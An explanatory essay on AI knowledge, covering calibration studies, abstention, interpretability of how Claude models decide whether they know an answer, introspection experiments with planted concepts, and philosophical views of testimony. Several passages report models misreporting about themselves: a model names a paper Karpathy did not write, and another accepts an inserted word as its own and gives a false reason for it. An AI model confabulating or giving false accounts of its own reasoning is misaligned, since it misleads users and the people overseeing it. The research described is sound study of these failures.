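In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had a model answer a question and then estimate the probability that its answer was true. The estimates were informative, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, which worked quite well on familiar kinds of question and less well on new ones.

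Later training can spoil calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less closely afterwards. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from 2025, GPT-4o got about 3% right and its stated confidence was typically off by almost 90 percentage points. GPT-5 got about 25% right and was off by about 50 points. The exam includes only questions that the models of the time got wrong, so it makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions.

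Models can learn to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones, so it must have had some way to distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

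Anthropic's researchers had found part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku earlier that year. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it replied that it did not know. Inside the model, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the researchers switched on the features for a familiar name, the model answered that Michael Batkin plays chess.

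The signal indicates whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Evidently, his name was familiar enough to suppress "I can't answer", but the model lacked the facts it needed. People make the same mistake when they feel sure they know an actor's name and then give the wrong one.

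### What a model can report about itself

A signal inside a model can stop a wrong answer even if the model can't report that signal. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice what is going on inside them. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting. It said this before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

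The best models succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even when Lindsey planted the pattern at the best place and strength. If the pattern was too weak, the model did not detect it, and if it was too strong, its answers became confused. But in 100 trials with nothing planted, Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice a thought, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's answer to an unrelated question, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually apologised and called the word an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and give a false reason for choosing it. The model therefore seems to check what it wrote against some record of what it was about to write.

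In 2026 Uzay Macar, Lindsey and colleagues found that models whose weights are public could also sometimes detect planted concepts without raising false alarms. The ability appeared only after the later stages of training, and the models detected far more concepts when the researchers suppressed the activity that normally makes them refuse requests. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

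None of this yet amounts to the access to reasons that a strict internalist requires for knowledge. A person who could say what was on her mind only one time in five couldn't be relied on to explain why she believed anything. An externalist doesn't require that access. If the internal marks of truth are beliefs, an externalist should say that current models know many simple facts, such as the capital of France, but don't know the birthdays they guess correctly.

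### Learning from a source that does not know

Even if the critics are right that a chatbot knows nothing, its users may still learn from it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher, Stella, whose religious faith leads her to reject the theory of evolution. Stella thinks it is her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. She does not know this, because she does not believe it. Lackey argues that her pupils, who believe what she tells them, do come to know it, because Stella's statements are reliable even though her beliefs are not.

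People can learn things from a source without the knowledge coming from someone who already had it. Stella's pupils may get their knowledge from the biologists whose books she has read, with Stella only passing it on, but the first person to read a thermometer on a mountain learns something that nobody knew before. Likewise, when a model produces a new theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the first mathematician to check the result may be the first to know it.

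A parrot can also be a source of knowledge. Suppose a maths teacher has taught her parrot to say "two plus two is four", and would never have taught it a false sum. A visitor who knows this can learn the sum from the parrot, but one who knows nothing about the teacher has no assurance that the sum is right. Brandom's parrot, which says "red" only when it sees something red, is more useful, because a colour-blind owner could rely on it to identify red things.

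Chatbots are harder to use well than either parrot because they are reliable about some things but not others, and often sound the same either way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a driver who sees a barn and correctly believes it is one, unaware that the area is full of painted barn fronts that would also have fooled him. Most people say that he does not know it is a barn. A student who accepts every reference a chatbot gives her is in the same position if half of them are made up, even when the one she is looking at is real.

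Readers are not good at telling the difference. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated how often models were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. The student can also look up the reference, and if she finds and reads the paper, she no longer has to rely on the chatbot.
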